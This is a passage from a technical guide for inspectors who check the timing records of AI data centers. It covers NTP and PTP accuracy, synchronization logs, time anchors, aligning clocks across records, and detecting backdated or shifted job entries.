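PTP calculates the offset in the same way and also assumes equal delays. It is more accurate mainly because it measures the delays better. The network card timestamps messages in hardware, so the timestamps don't include delays from the operating system. According to Deshpande and colleagues, ordinary commercial cards make timestamping errors of at most 8 nanoseconds. Some switches also measure how long each PTP message waits inside them and write that duration into the message so the receiver can subtract it. These switches are expensive, and without them uneven traffic can still make PTP less accurate.

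Published accuracy figures come from very different kinds of evidence. In *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure*, Elbakoury and Sharma (2026) state which results they calculated, which they measured, and which are illustrations for hypothetical clusters. The results for clusters of 512 to 16,384 accelerators are illustrations. Their physical test used five machines synchronized by NTP, and in about 45% of 100,000 probes the timestamps put two events in the wrong order. This shows that NTP is too coarse to order events a few microseconds apart, but an inspector checking when a job started doesn't need that precision.

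In *Timekeeping infrastructure for the Catalina Sky Survey*, Seaman and Gibbs (2018) compare the clocks of several computers at an Arizona observatory with a clock that followed satellite signals. The comparisons lasted one or two weeks.

| Setting | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven public NTP services, queried from Sweden (Huppert and colleagues) | 90% of offsets within 0.06 ms for the best service and 33 ms for the worst | Measured, but includes errors from unequal delays |
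| Two Google cloud machines using NTP for a week (Yang, Jeong and colleagues) | Error bound of 1 to 92 ms | Calculated from logged values; the actual error can be smaller |
| Desktop computer using NTP from a satellite clock on the local network (Seaman and Gibbs) | Well under 1 ms | Measured |
| Telescope control computer using NTP (Seaman and Gibbs) | Errors of up to half a second | Measured |
| PTP within a cluster (Elbakoury and Sharma) | 50 to 100 nanoseconds | Stated as typical, not among their measured results |
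| Hardware timestamps for accelerator events (Elbakoury and Sharma) | 56 nanoseconds | Design target |
| Switches that mark delayed time messages (Deshpande and colleagues) | About 85% less clock error over up to seven switches | Simulated |

The assumption of 0.1 seconds is therefore reasonable for well-run servers. Improving on it hardly helps with the job table, since the scheduler drops fractions of a second. The assumption does not hold for every machine, however. The telescope computer used NTP throughout, but its clock was close to correct only after each restart and then drifted again.

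Clocks that nobody maintains can be much less accurate. In the 2007 survey mentioned earlier, Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) sampled web servers regularly for more than six months. *Improving the measurement of system time on remote hosts* (Smith, 2010) describes the roughly one in four servers whose clocks were more than ten seconds wrong. About 41% of those clocks were fast, by up to a day, and 59% were slow, by an average of 21 days. Two clocks that were a century behind caused most of that average, which was about three and a half hours without them.

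Smith also found a fault in *clockdiff*, one of the tools the survey used. It works correctly only when two clocks differ by no more than twelve hours, and it silently adjusts any larger difference, so a badly wrong clock can look almost right. An inspector should keep the raw timestamps from any measurement as well as the tool's result.

### What the logs contain

Elbakoury and Sharma point out that neither NTP nor PTP attaches an error estimate to individual timestamps. A job's start time in the scheduler's table looks the same whether the clock was right or an hour wrong. To find the error, the inspector has to look up the same moment in the machine's synchronization log. Linux servers commonly use one of two NTP programs, ntpd or chrony. *Monitoring Options* and the chrony manual describe the files these programs can write.

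| Program | File | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| ntpd | rawstats | All four timestamps of each exchange, with root delay and root dispersion |
| ntpd | peerstats | Offset, delay and dispersion for each measurement |
| ntpd | loopstats | Offset and frequency correction at each clock update |
| ntpd | protostats | Significant events, such as changes in synchronization |
| chrony | measurements | Offset, delay and dispersion for each valid measurement |
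| chrony | statistics | Estimated offset and drift rate against each source |
| chrony | tracking | Frequency, offset and maximum estimated error at each update |
| chrony | selection | Which time sources the program used or rejected, and whether they answered |
| chrony | tempcomp | Temperature readings and the drift correction based on them |

These files exist only if an administrator turned them on. Without them, chrony still writes a message to the general system log whenever it begins to correct an error of more than one second, unless someone changed that threshold. At the default setting, an error of half a second would not appear in that log.

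Chrony's tracking log is the most useful single file. Its last column gives the maximum estimated error since the previous update, which is 8.3 milliseconds in the manual's sample line. If that column stays below 0.1 seconds for the whole period under inspection, the log supports the assumption for that machine.

The sign of an offset has different meanings in different chrony logs. A positive number means that the local clock is slow in the measurements log, but fast in the statistics and tracking logs. The tracking log also has a column for the remaining correction, where positive means slow. An inspector who mixes these up will double an error while trying to remove it. ntpd's files give the date as a day number and the time as seconds since midnight, so a line that begins "50935 75440.031" is from 2 May 1998 at 20:57:20.

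PTP daemons report each machine's offset from the master clock and whether the correction process has settled. On Linux, the usual daemon, ptp4l, sets the clock on the network card. A second program, phc2sys, then copies the time to the operating system's clock, which stamps the job table. The inspector needs the output of both programs, because if phc2sys stopped, the operating system's clock can be wrong even when the network card's clock is right. PTP normally distributes atomic time, which is 37 seconds ahead of UTC, so a missing conversion is the likely cause of an error of exactly 37 seconds.

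### Rebuilding a clock's past error

To estimate a clock's error at a moment between two regular updates, the inspector can interpolate linearly between the logged offsets and use the larger of the two logged error bounds. Polls are usually frequent enough for this to work. NTP allows polling intervals from 16 seconds to 36 hours, and 64 to 1,024 seconds is a common range.

Longer gaps need more care. Let the last measurement before the gap give a clock offset of *a*, with an error bound of *e*, and let the first one after it give *b*, with the same bound. If the clock's corrected drift never exceeded a rate *r*, then at a moment *s* seconds after the first measurement and *u* seconds before the second, the offset must lie within both of these ranges:

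*a* ± (*e* + *r* × *s*)

*b* ± (*e* + *r* × *u*)

Suppose the scheduler lost contact with its time servers at 22:00 on the evening before the example job and regained it 24 hours later. Its clock was correct before the gap and 0.6 seconds fast afterwards, both to within 0.01 seconds. The job ended at 14:00, 16 hours into the gap. Linear interpolation gives an offset of +0.4 seconds at that time. With a maximum drift of 15 ppm, the offset was between −0.87 and +0.87 seconds based on the first measurement, and between +0.16 and +1.04 based on the second. The clock was therefore between 0.16 and 0.87 seconds fast. The error bound for the job's end rises from 2.1 seconds to about 2.9, which is still small.

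This calculation assumes that nobody set the clock during the gap. Someone could have moved it back two hours at 23:00 and restored it at 21:00 the next day, and the two measurements would look the same. To exclude that, the inspector needs other records from inside the gap, such as log lines that record both wall-clock time and time since boot. If none exist, the inspector has no upper limit on the error during those hours and should treat the job's times as unsupported.

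A clock can still be wrong after a gap ends. As Yang, Jeong and colleagues explain, ntpd's gradual correction moves the clock by at most 0.5 milliseconds per second, so removing a one-second error takes at least 2,000 seconds. By default, ntpd instead sets the clock in one step if the error stays above 128 milliseconds, and exits if the error exceeds 1,000 seconds. Chrony can make gradual corrections much faster, so the inspector should check which program the machine ran and how the operator configured it.

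### Testing whether the logs are genuine

An inspector can test the logs for consistency with simple arithmetic. The offset in ntpd's peerstats file should agree with the one calculated from the four timestamps in rawstats, and no round-trip delay should be negative. These tests would expose a forger who changed only the offsets, but not one who wrote a script to produce both the offsets and the raw timestamps, so the inspector also has to look at how the clock behaved over time.

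A sudden jump in the clock's offset should have a matching event in the system log, such as a restart or a return from a network failure. At 0.5 milliseconds per second, ntpd would need 167 days to remove a two-hour error gradually, so a clock that recovered from one within a day must have jumped. If the log shows a gradual recovery, it is false or incomplete.

**Breaks in the drift rate.** Each clock has a characteristic frequency error, which the daemon records at every update and which normally changes slowly. If the error is about −3.5 ppm for months and then +12 ppm the next day, the operator may have replaced the main circuit board or changed the software. Maintenance records should show which. If neither happened, the later entries may come from another machine. Chrony's statistics file also counts how often the measurements cross a fitted straight line. The count should be about half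 the number of measurements, and a much lower count means that the clock stopped drifting steadily.

**Missing polls.** A machine that polls a server every 64 seconds should make 1,350 polls a day, and one that polls every 1,024 seconds should make about 84. Chrony's selection log records the results of the last eight polls as a code, in which 377 means that all eight got valid replies. Missing polls are common and often have innocent causes, but they widen the error bound. The inspector can compare the logged polls with the network flow records, since every real poll sends a packet. Any poll that appears only in the log needs an explanation.

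**Drift that does not follow temperature.** Deshpande and colleagues describe a strong link between a clock's drift and the temperature of its crystal. A computer's clock frequency can change by a few ppm over a normal day. Heavy work heats an AI server, so its clock frequency may change when a large job starts. A change of 0.5 ppm would shift the clock by about half a millisecond between polls 1,024 seconds apart, which an inspector could see if the time server is on the local network. The inspector can compare the drift with the server controller's temperature readings.

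The temperature test has limits because crystals differ in how much they respond and in which direction, and good cooling can hide the effect. The inspector should first measure the response of the same server during undisputed jobs. Chrony's tempcomp file can't replace this measurement, because chrony calculates the correction in it from the temperature reading, so the two will always agree. A daily pattern can also have causes other than temperature. Seaman and Gibbs thought the difference in workload between day and night was a likely reason for the telescope computer's daily pattern.

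When a time server goes wrong, the logs of all the machines that rely on it should show the change. If the server jumps ahead by 50 milliseconds at 04:00, each machine should measure an offset about 50 milliseconds higher at its next poll. A machine with several time sources may reject the bad one, and chrony's selection log marks such rejections with an "x". A log that shows neither the disturbance nor a rejection probably doesn't come from a machine that used that server.

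Schatz, Mohay and Clark (2006), in *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence*, observed machines sharing a clock error. As Smith describes the study, a small company's main Windows server had no reliable time source, and its error grew from about eight seconds to about ten over a month. Most of the workstations took their time from that server and drifted with it. A forger who writes each machine's log separately has to reproduce even small shared movements like these. Copying one log to many machines would give them all the same measurement noise, which should differ between machines.

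### When the operator controls the time server

The main weakness of synchronization logs is that they can miss an error shared by every clock. On the Windows network, each workstation agreed closely with its server while all of them were about ten seconds wrong. If an operator sets the site's time server two hours slow, the other machines will follow it, and their logs will show offsets of only a few milliseconds. The error bound in the logs doesn't reveal this common shift, because it is calculated as if the time at the top of the chain were correct.

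An NTP server's reported "stratum" doesn't prove that its time is correct. Stratum 1 means that a server is attached directly to a reference clock, but a 1999 survey that Smith cites found that 391 of 907 servers reporting stratum 1 were more than ten seconds wrong. Many had a faulty default setting and were using their own ordinary clocks as the reference. An inspector should therefore ask where each site server got its time, and request that server's logs as well.

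Someone who controls only the network can do less. Jiang, Tan and Easwaran (2020) explain in *Resilience Bounds of Network Clock Synchronization with Fault Correction* that delaying time messages in one direction biases the measured offset, even if the messages are encrypted and authenticated. But the bias can't exceed half the round-trip delay, and they note that NTP rejects exchanges that take longer than one second. Delay alone can therefore move a clock by at most half a second, which is too little to matter for a job table that records times in whole seconds. To move a clock by hours, the operator has to supply a false time or change the clock directly.

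Comparing the machines' clocks with each other helps against isolated faults. Jiang and colleagues prove that if every pair among *N* machines compares clocks, a central computer can correct up to *N*/2 − 1 faulty comparisons, rounded down. That is one faulty comparison for four machines and four for ten. These comparisons establish the machines' times relative to each other, so they cannot detect a shift common to all the clocks unless one of the clocks belongs to someone else.

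The inspector can provide that clock. According to Deshpande and colleagues, good reference clocks that follow GPS or similar satellites stay within 40 to 100 nanoseconds of UTC. Seaman and Gibbs used such a clock at the observatory to monitor the other computers continuously, with an alarm if any exceeded a set offset. An inspector's clock on the site's network could do the same, and the inspector would own the log. The clock would detect any error above one millisecond if the network round trip takes less than that.

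A satellite time receiver needs an antenna with a clear view of the sky, and someone nearby can jam or imitate the satellite signals. Seaman and Gibbs also warn that some cheap receivers contain no oscillator and stop providing time as soon as they lose the signal. A device with a good oscillator keeps accurate time through an interruption and lets the inspector notice if the satellite time suddenly jumps. The inspector can also check the device against several time servers outside the site.

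Such a clock can measure errors only from the day it is installed. Smith describes how an examiner can measure a computer's clock repeatedly and form a hypothesis about its past behaviour. That is reasonable for steady drift, but a clock that is accurate today could have been two hours wrong last March. A machine could also report the correct time to the inspector while its scheduler used a false one. The inspector therefore still needs time anchors, which are events timestamped by both the site's records and a trusted clock.

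### Limits set by authentication systems

Even if the synchronization logs are missing, a machine that was working normally cannot have had an arbitrarily wrong clock. Many systems put the time into the messages that prove a user's or machine's identity, so that nobody can reuse an old message. The receiver compares that time with its own clock and rejects the message if the difference is too large.

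| System | Usual limit | Whose clock the receiver uses |
|---|---|---|
| MUNGE | 5 minutes | Another machine at the site |
| Kerberos | 5 minutes | Usually another machine at the site |
| Signed requests to Amazon's cloud | 5 minutes for most services, 15 for its S3 storage service | Amazon |

Machines in a Slurm cluster usually authenticate each other with MUNGE credentials, which are valid for 300 seconds by default. MUNGE also rejects credentials dated too far in the future. If the operator set only the scheduler's clock two hours slow, the other machines would reject its credentials and jobs would stop starting. MUNGE's error messages would describe the credentials as "expired" or "rewound". To keep jobs starting after the change, the operator would have to change every machine's clock together or extend the time limit, so the inspector should ask for the configuration and its history.

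Kerberos, a common login system, also allows clocks to differ by five minutes by default, but a successful login is weaker evidence. In MIT's widely used version, the client software can detect that its clock differs from the login server's and, by default, compensates in its messages without changing the machine's clock. A machine with a badly wrong clock may therefore still log in.

Signed cloud requests are more useful, because the operator doesn't control the cloud provider's clock. A successful request to most Amazon services shows that the machine's clock was within about five minutes of Amazon's at that moment, unless the tool that sent the request corrected for a wrong clock. Some of Amazon's programming tools can do this, much as Kerberos does, so the inspector has to check which tool sent the request and how the operator configured it.

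The inspector can add these limits together. If the scheduler's clock was within five minutes of Amazon's, and another machine exchanged valid MUNGE messages with the scheduler at about the same time, the other machine was within ten minutes of Amazon's clock. That limit is thousands of times looser than one from a good synchronization log, but it rules out a two-hour common shift. At the example site, where the operator is the cloud provider, the inspector would need to find an outside service that the machines used, such as storage rented from another company.

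## Putting the records on one timeline

Synchronization logs describe each clock separately, and some machines will have no usable logs. To compare the records with one another, an inspector can use events that appear in two of them. Apart from any recording delay, the difference between an event's two timestamps shows how far apart the clocks were. The procedure has six steps:

1. Convert every time to UTC.
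2. Find events that appear in two records.
3. Estimate the offset between the two clocks from those events.
4. Fit a line that allows for drift as well as offset.
5. Inspect the residuals, which are the time differences left over after removing the fitted offset and drift.
6. Add the remaining error to the error bound of every aligned time.

The inspector should choose one record as the reference, normally the one whose clock has the best evidence behind it, and align each of the others directly with it. If the inspector instead aligns the flow records with the rack readings and the rack readings with the job table, the errors of both alignments add up.

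### Time zones and the Supercloud case

Time zones come first because they cause the largest errors. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had to solve this problem in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* to forecast the power draw of the 448 accelerators in the MIT Supercloud, the university cluster described earlier. Their data, Slurm job records and power readings taken every 100 milliseconds, ran from 5 February to 1 October 2021.

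The scheduler recorded times in UTC, but the power readings used US Eastern local time. The researchers matched the starts and ends of jobs in the two records and found an offset of 5 hours before 14 March 2021, when US clocks went forward for daylight saving, and 4 hours after it. A job that ran from 06:30 to 07:30 UTC that morning would have had power readings from 01:30 to 03:30 local time, so it would have appeared to last two hours.

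After converting the readings to UTC, the researchers compared the number of accelerators that had power readings with the number that the scheduler had allocated. The median ratio was 1.00, and the ratio was at least 0.86 in 90% of minutes. In the other 10%, more than 14% of the allocated accelerators had no readings, which an inspector would want explained.

The ratio is a better test for missing data than for wrong times. Jobs longer than a day accounted for 70% of the accelerator-hours, so most of the busy accelerators would still have been busy an hour earlier or later. The ratio could therefore have stayed close to 1 for much of the time even if the series was an hour out of place. Evidence about timing comes from the starts and ends of jobs. Samsi and colleagues explain that these were unusually easy to find on the Supercloud because Slurm switched the accelerator readings on and off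 with each job. At most sites, the inspector has to look for a rise in power.

### Matching single events

The best events for matching are large, sudden and rare. When the example job starts, 4,000 accelerators go from idle to full load, and few other events at the site look like that. The job table also lists the machines the job used, so the inspector can look for the rise in the right racks.

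Matching job starts to changes in power is much less reliable when the power reading covers a whole cluster. On the Supercloud, Yao and colleagues found that changes in the number of allocated accelerators explained only 31% of the variance in five-minute power changes. The rest came from changes within running jobs, so a rise in total power may not be caused by a job starting.

Some jobs barely affect power. In tests at the Orfeo data center, Pasianotto and colleagues measured 23 storage servers that drew about 9.2 kilowatts when idle and only 9.65 under heavy use, while network traffic to them reached about 15 gigabytes a second. For a job that mostly moves data, the network records therefore show a clearer event than the power readings.

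Pairing each event with the event closest in time in the other record can hide a large clock error. Suppose a site starts a similar job every ten minutes, and one clock is ten minutes fast. Each start will pair with the wrong job, and the clocks will seem to agree. To avoid this, the inspector should match jobs by their size and machines as well as their times, and use irregularly spaced events.

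Another safeguard is to estimate the offset many times and use the most common result. *TelecomTS* (2025) did this with two 5G network logs that were about two seconds apart. It cut one log into 300-millisecond windows, slid each window along the other log in 30-millisecond steps, and noted where the window fitted best. A minority of bad matches therefore had no effect on the final offset.

The measured difference also includes recording delay. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that a central machine on the supercomputer Summit stamped power readings after an average delay of 2.5 seconds. A job's power rise would therefore appear 2.5 seconds late on average, even if every clock were perfect. An inspector can line up the records by removing the whole difference, but has to measure the delay separately to judge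 whether a clock was wrong.

### Comparing whole series

Cross-correlation uses the entire series, so the inspector doesn't have to identify any events. The inspector resamples both series to the same time step, subtracts each one's average, and then calculates

*C*(*k*) = sum over *t* of *x*(*t*) × *y*(*t* + *k*)

for many possible shifts *k*. *C* is largest when the peaks of one series coincide with the peaks of the other, so the best *k* is the estimated offset. *Decoy State based Time Synchronization* (2026) uses this method to align the two ends of a quantum communication link. It also finds the difference in clock rates, by stretching and compressing one of the series until the match is best.

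A related method aligns power data from different sensors, whose readings can differ in scale. *FaasMeter* (2024) divides each signal by its average and looks for the time shift that minimizes the squared differences between the signals. This was necessary because readings from server controllers lagged well behind those from the processor's own sensors.

Whole-series methods fail in several situations:

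- **The load does not change.** *Self-Assessment and Correction of Sensor Synchronization* (2024) makes this point about motion sensors, whose offset is impossible to estimate while the rotation they measure stays constant. A job that runs at a steady 4.8 megawatts for twelve hours likewise gives timing information only at its start and end.
- **The load repeats.** For periodic signals, cross-correlation finds the shift only up to a whole number of periods, as *Cyclicity Analysis of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2024) shows. If a training job pauses every 30 minutes to save its progress, shifts of 0, 30 and 60 minutes can fit almost equally well.
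- **The load changes slowly.** *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) analyzed records from three real clusters. The load had to shift by 127 to 561 minutes before its correlation with itself fell to 0.5. The peak of *C* is therefore very broad, and a little noise can move it by many minutes.
- **The offset changes.** Drift or a clock reset during the period blurs the peak or produces two peaks.

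Slow changes are the easiest of these problems to fix. The inspector can correlate the differences between successive readings, which gives sudden steps more weight than the general level of the load. If the offset changes over time, the inspector can divide the series into shorter periods and estimate the offset for each.

Cooling can bias a comparison with a whole-site meter. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) models cooling equipment as responding to a rise in computing only after a delay, and then gradually. If cooling accounts for 20% of a job's power and responds five minutes late, the rise in site power comes one minute late on average, and the inspector could mistake that delay for a clock offset.

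Cross-correlation gives a rough offset that narrows the search for matching events, and those events then give a more precise offset. If the two offsets differ by more than their errors allow, the inspector may have matched the wrong events or picked the wrong correlation peak.

### Fitting offset and drift

With several matched events, the inspector can fit a straight line:

time in B = *a* + *b* × time in A

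Here *a* is the offset when A's count of seconds begins, and *b* is the rate of clock B relative to clock A. If *b* is 1.00002, B gains 20 microseconds on A every second, which is a relative drift of 20 ppm. Because *b* is so close to 1, it is easier to work with the difference *d* between the two times of each event. If *x* is the event's time in A, the least-squares estimates are

*b* − 1 = Σ(*x* − mean *x*)(*d* − mean *d*) / Σ(*x* − mean *x*)²

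*a* = mean *d* − (*b* − 1) × mean *x*

Events far apart in time give the best estimate of the drift, since the same error in *d* tilts a long line less than a short one. One badly wrong match can still tilt the line considerably. The inspector can check for this by taking the median of the slopes between every pair of events.

Sometimes no straight line fits one clock's times to another's. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* describes an attack that left traces on a firewall and two web servers. The firewall and one server recorded the same duration for their part of the event, but the other server recorded five seconds, which did not match the firewall's figure. Shifting every time in a log by a constant leaves durations unchanged, so it could not reconcile these two logs.

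If the line fits well, the residuals scatter around zero without a pattern, within the range that polling and rounding can produce. A curve suggests that the drift rate changed, for instance with temperature. A sudden step suggests that someone or something set the clock. A single large residual may come from a wrong match or a false entry.

On the Supercloud, a single line fitted across the daylight saving change would have been misleading. If jobs started at an even rate over the eight months, the line would show a clock gaining about 12 seconds a day, or 138 ppm. That rate is believable for an uncorrected clock, but the residuals would reach 34 minutes and jump by an hour on 14 March. Fitting a separate line on each side of a jump avoids this error.

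### Time anchors

A perfect fit between two of the operator's records shows only that their clocks agree with each other. To connect them to UTC, the inspector needs time anchors, which are events that a trusted clock also timestamped. *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for examining personal computers.

An anchor pairs a machine's own timestamp with one from an outside clock, and it is local or remote depending on where the outside timestamp is stored. In a local anchor, both timestamps are on the machine, as when a saved web page includes the web server's time. A remote anchor requires a record from somewhere else, such as a phone company's call log. At a data center, a saved reply from an outside software supplier would be a local anchor, and the supplier's own log of the download would provide a remote one. Remote anchors are usually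 harder for the operator to falsify, but the inspector may need legal authority to get them, and the other company may already have deleted its logs.

Vanini and colleagues tested the idea on two copies of a Windows computer. They left one clock correct and set the other back by about three hours. On the second machine, the browser history recorded a Google search at 13:10:52, but the search address contained Google's own time, 16:05:55. The computer's clock was therefore 2 hours 55 minutes behind Google's.

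Anchors can also mislead. On the machine with the correct clock, the researchers reloaded the search page at 11:36:01. The address still contained the time of the original search, 10:44:59, so the clock appeared to be 51 minutes fast. An outside server's clock can also be wrong. The inspector should therefore collect anchors from several independent sources. *Timestamp analysis for quality validation of network forensic data* (2016) proposes doing this with captured network traffic, by comparing local log times with the times in replies from many outside web servers.

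The outside clock must also be one the operator cannot change. Vanini and colleagues give the example of a laptop that synchronizes with its owner's phone, whose clock a suspect could also have changed. A second data center belonging to the same operator would have the same weakness.

Schatz and colleagues used remote anchors to reconstruct a computer's past clock error. When someone visits a website through a proxy (a server that passes on web requests), the browser and the proxy each record the visit. They automatically matched browser records with the proxy's logs and compared the times. They found that real clocks did not behave as examiners commonly assumed, and that ordinary browser records were enough to work out in general how a computer's clock had run over a period. A data center could supply similar pairs of records if its servers download software or data through a proxy that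 another company runs.

### What anchors prove about events between them

Vanini and colleagues call an event that leaves an anchor, such as the Google search, an "anchoring event". The anchor is direct evidence about the clock at that moment. Creating a file usually leaves no outside timestamp, so an examiner must rely on anchors before and after it. In one of their tests, with a correct clock, the nearest anchors were 1 hour 36 minutes before the file's creation and 1 hour 11 minutes after it. Both showed the correct time, but the researchers rated them as only weak evidence that the clock was right when the file was created.

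Even much closer anchors would not establish when an event happened. The paper gives the example of a file with a recorded access time of 10:02, between two anchors. If the clock was five hours slow when the user opened the file, the access happened at 15:02. The entry appears to belong between the anchors only because the examiner sorted the records by their stated times.

The same trick would work on a job table. Suppose outside anchors show that the scheduler's clock was right at 01:50 and 02:10. At 15:00 the same day, the operator sets the clock back to 02:00, starts a job, and restores the correct time. The job's recorded start time will fall between the two anchors, although the job began almost thirteen hours after the second one. The inspector therefore also needs to look for time anomalies, which are signs within the records that a clock jumped.

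A start time in Slurm's table has no outside timestamp. But if a job downloads something from an outside server as soon as it begins, that download can provide one. The inspector could ask the operator to include such a download in every large job.

### Creating anchors with supervised jobs

An inspector on site can have the operator run a test job instead of waiting for a suitable event. The inspector notes the job's start and end on a trusted clock and later finds the job in every record. One test can measure the combined clock offset and recording delay of the scheduler, rack meters, network devices and utility meter.

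The on-off program that McDaniel and colleagues used to test power sensors would be suitable, because the user can choose the length of each period. They ran it on up to 512 accelerators, coordinated to start each active period together. The program keeps the chips busy with simple arithmetic, so the inspector does not have to allow for the minutes a model takes to load.

Each period in the test pattern has to be long enough for the slowest record to capture. In McDaniel and colleagues' tests, sensors whose values updated every 100 milliseconds often missed shorter changes, no matter how often a program read them. The example site's rack meters, which the collector reads every 30 seconds, would miss a ten-second burst. A test for them could have active and idle periods of 4, 7, 3 and 11 minutes, an irregular pattern that fits the records at only one offset.

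The utility meter needs a longer and larger test. Running 1,000 accelerators at full load for 45 minutes adds 1.2 megawatts to the site's draw and uses 750 accelerator-hours. The run always covers at least two complete 15-minute metering intervals, each with an extra 0.3 megawatt-hours.

An inspector who brought an independent power meter and put it on a test rack would know when the power actually rose, and could separate the delay within the job from the delay in the records. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which researchers ran a similar on-off load and measured it with an external meter 3,000 times a second. The meter reproduced the sharp steps better than the accelerator's own readings did.

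*FinGraV* (2024) applies the same principle inside a single server. It reads an accelerator's internal time counter from the main processor and separately measures how long such a reading takes, then uses both to match the accelerator's power log to the processor's clock. An inspector could take the same kind of measurement on any device that reports its time on request.

Supervised jobs, like a clock that the inspector installs, cannot reveal clock errors from before the visit, but they can help estimate past delays. The inspector should choose the test times without giving notice and get the records through the operator's usual export process, so that they pass through the same software as the older records. The measured delays are then a reasonable guide to past delays if the equipment and settings haven't changed.

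### Deciding which event came first

Once the records are on one timeline, the inspector can apply the ordering rule given earlier, that one event certainly came before another only if their times differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. Heinzl and Nissl apply this rule to an attacker who reads a password file on one computer and later logs in to another. The inspector can establish that order from the two timestamps only if the gap between them is larger than the greatest possible difference between the two computers' clocks.

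The rule is stricter than necessary when most of the error goes in one direction. To show that event 1 came before event 2, the inspector needs to consider only how early timestamp 1 could be and how late timestamp 2 could be. Under that rule, the inspector at the example site can conclude that a rack reached full load before a job started only if the gap exceeds 38.2 seconds. With the separate early and late limits calculated above, a gap of 2.2 seconds is enough.

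Within one machine, a constant offset doesn't affect the order of events. Heinzl and Nissl add the conditions that the clock never runs backwards and that the analyst has a rule for entries with equal times.

Cause and effect can establish an order without any timestamps. A server cannot start a job before the scheduler's command reaches it. If the server's log shows the job starting three seconds before the scheduler's log shows the command being sent, the server's clock was at least three seconds behind the scheduler's, unless rounding or a late entry in the scheduler's log accounts for some of the gap. A reply from the server limits how far behind its clock could have been. Each pair of messages narrows the range of possible offsets, even if neither machine kept synchronization logs.

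### An alignment at the example site

Suppose the collector that reads the rack meters has no synchronization logs, so the inspector can't assume that its clock stayed within 0.1 seconds of UTC. The scheduler's synchronization logs are complete, so the inspector uses its clock as the reference. The collector's file is in local time, two hours ahead of UTC, so the inspector first subtracts two hours from every timestamp in it.

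The inspector then chooses six large, undisputed training jobs from the ten days around the example job. For each job, *d* is the time of the first full-load rack reading minus the start time in the job table.

| Day | *d* (seconds) | Fitted line (seconds) | Residual (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 244 | 240 | +4 |
| 2 | 235 | 244 | −9 |
| 4 | 251 | 248 | +3 |
| 6 | 254 | 252 | +2 |
| 8 | 259 | 256 | +3 |
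| 10 | 257 | 260 | −3 |

The fitted line begins at 240 seconds and rises by 2 seconds a day, so the collector's clock gained about 23 ppm on the scheduler's. The residuals have no obvious pattern, and all are smaller than 15 seconds, which is half the 30-second interval between rack readings.

Most of the 240 seconds is not clock error. In supervised runs of the same training software, full load appeared in the rack readings an average of 200 seconds after the logged start, once the inspector had corrected for the collector's clock error during the visit. About 180 seconds of that was the job's ramp-up. The collector's clock was therefore 40 seconds ahead of the scheduler's on day 0. With time counted in seconds from then, the alignment is

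collector time = 40 + 1.000023 × scheduler time

The inspector left the example job, which started on day 7, out of the fit because a false start time would have pulled the fitted line towards it. By day 7 the collector's clock was 40 + 14 = 54 seconds ahead. Its file has the first full-load reading at 04:04:20 local time, which is 02:04:20 UTC before correction and 02:03:26 after. That is 206 seconds after the logged start of 02:00:00, 6 seconds more than the expected delay of 200. Based on the scatter of the six residuals, a new job should fall within about 17 seconds of the line 95% of the time, so a 6-second residual is unremarkable.

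The inspector now has to account for the remaining error. On day 7, the line is uncertain by 7.4 seconds at the 95% level. The average delay from the supervised runs is uncertain by 3 seconds, and the scheduler's own clock by 0.1 seconds. These add up to 10.5 seconds, which replaces the 0.1 seconds originally assumed for the collector's clock. Adding 36 seconds for averaging, polling and the query gives an error bound of 46.5 seconds for an aligned rack reading on that day.

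If two racks reach full load 30 seconds apart, the inspector therefore can't use this bound to tell which was first. Even a conclusion that passes the test is not completely certain, because part of the bound is a 95% range, not an absolute limit.

The line is much less reliable outside the ten days. By day 40, its uncertainty would be about 66 seconds, even if the drift rate had stayed the same. An inspector interested in day 40 should find matching events near that date.

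So far, the alignment uses only the operator's records, and it would look the same if all their timestamps were shifted by the same amount. The electricity company's meter provides an outside check. It records 15-minute totals, but it can date a large step in load more precisely than that. The example job draws 4.8 megawatts at full load, which adds 1.2 megawatt-hours over a full interval. If the total for 02:00 to 02:15 is only 1.0 megawatt-hour above the level before the job, the missing 0.2 megawatt-hours equal 2.5 minutes at full load. The meter data are then consistent with a sudden step at 02:02:30, which fits a job that started at 02:00 and took about three minutes to reach full load.

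The main difficulty is estimating how much power the rest of the site drew. If its average draw during that interval differed from the inspector's estimate by 0.1 megawatts, the calculated time would shift by 19 seconds, and a difference of 1 megawatt would shift it by more than three minutes. The inspector should subtract the power of other racks where possible, and allow for the meter's 10-second clock error and the delay before cooling responds. The calculation works best for jobs that start while the rest of the site is quiet.

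## How backdated and shifted entries show up

Once the records are on one timeline, unfalsified records of the same event should differ by no more than their error bounds and normal delays allow. A false time usually creates a larger difference, and where it appears depends on how the operator falsified the time.

| Falsification | Where it tends to show | What can still look normal |
|---|---|---|
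| Live clock change | Since-boot times, record numbers, and residuals against machines with other clocks | Any search for edited records |
| Backdated entry | Record numbers, the database's log of changes, and older copies of the table | The times in the entry itself |
| Shifted entry | Power without a job, or a job without power | Record numbers |
| Common shift | Records at the electricity company, network carrier or cloud provider | Comparisons among the operator's own records |

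### Live clock changes

In the earlier example, the operator set the scheduler's clock back from 15:00 to 02:00, started a job and then restored the correct time. The time anchors did not reveal the change, but the job numbers can, because Slurm numbers jobs in the order it accepts them.

| Job number | Submit time in the table |
|---|---|
| 81,240 | 14:50 |
| 81,241 | 02:00 |
| 81,242 | 15:10 |

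The clock must have gone back before the second submission and forward again before the third. If the job ran for 12 hours, its recorded duration is also wrong. The job ended at 03:00 the next morning, after the operator had corrected the clock, so the table shows a 25-hour job that drew no power for the first 13 hours.

Logs that include since-boot time allow a more direct test. Subtracting the since-boot time from the wall-clock time gives the machine's start time, which should stay the same until the next restart. For the two neighbouring log entries in the first section, the result falls from 12:06:40 to 11:06:40 because the wall clock went back an hour. NetFlow version 9 headers contain both times, so an inspector can run this test on routers and switches too. Even without tampering, the results vary by about a second because the header omits fractions of a second, and they change slowly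 as the clock drifts.

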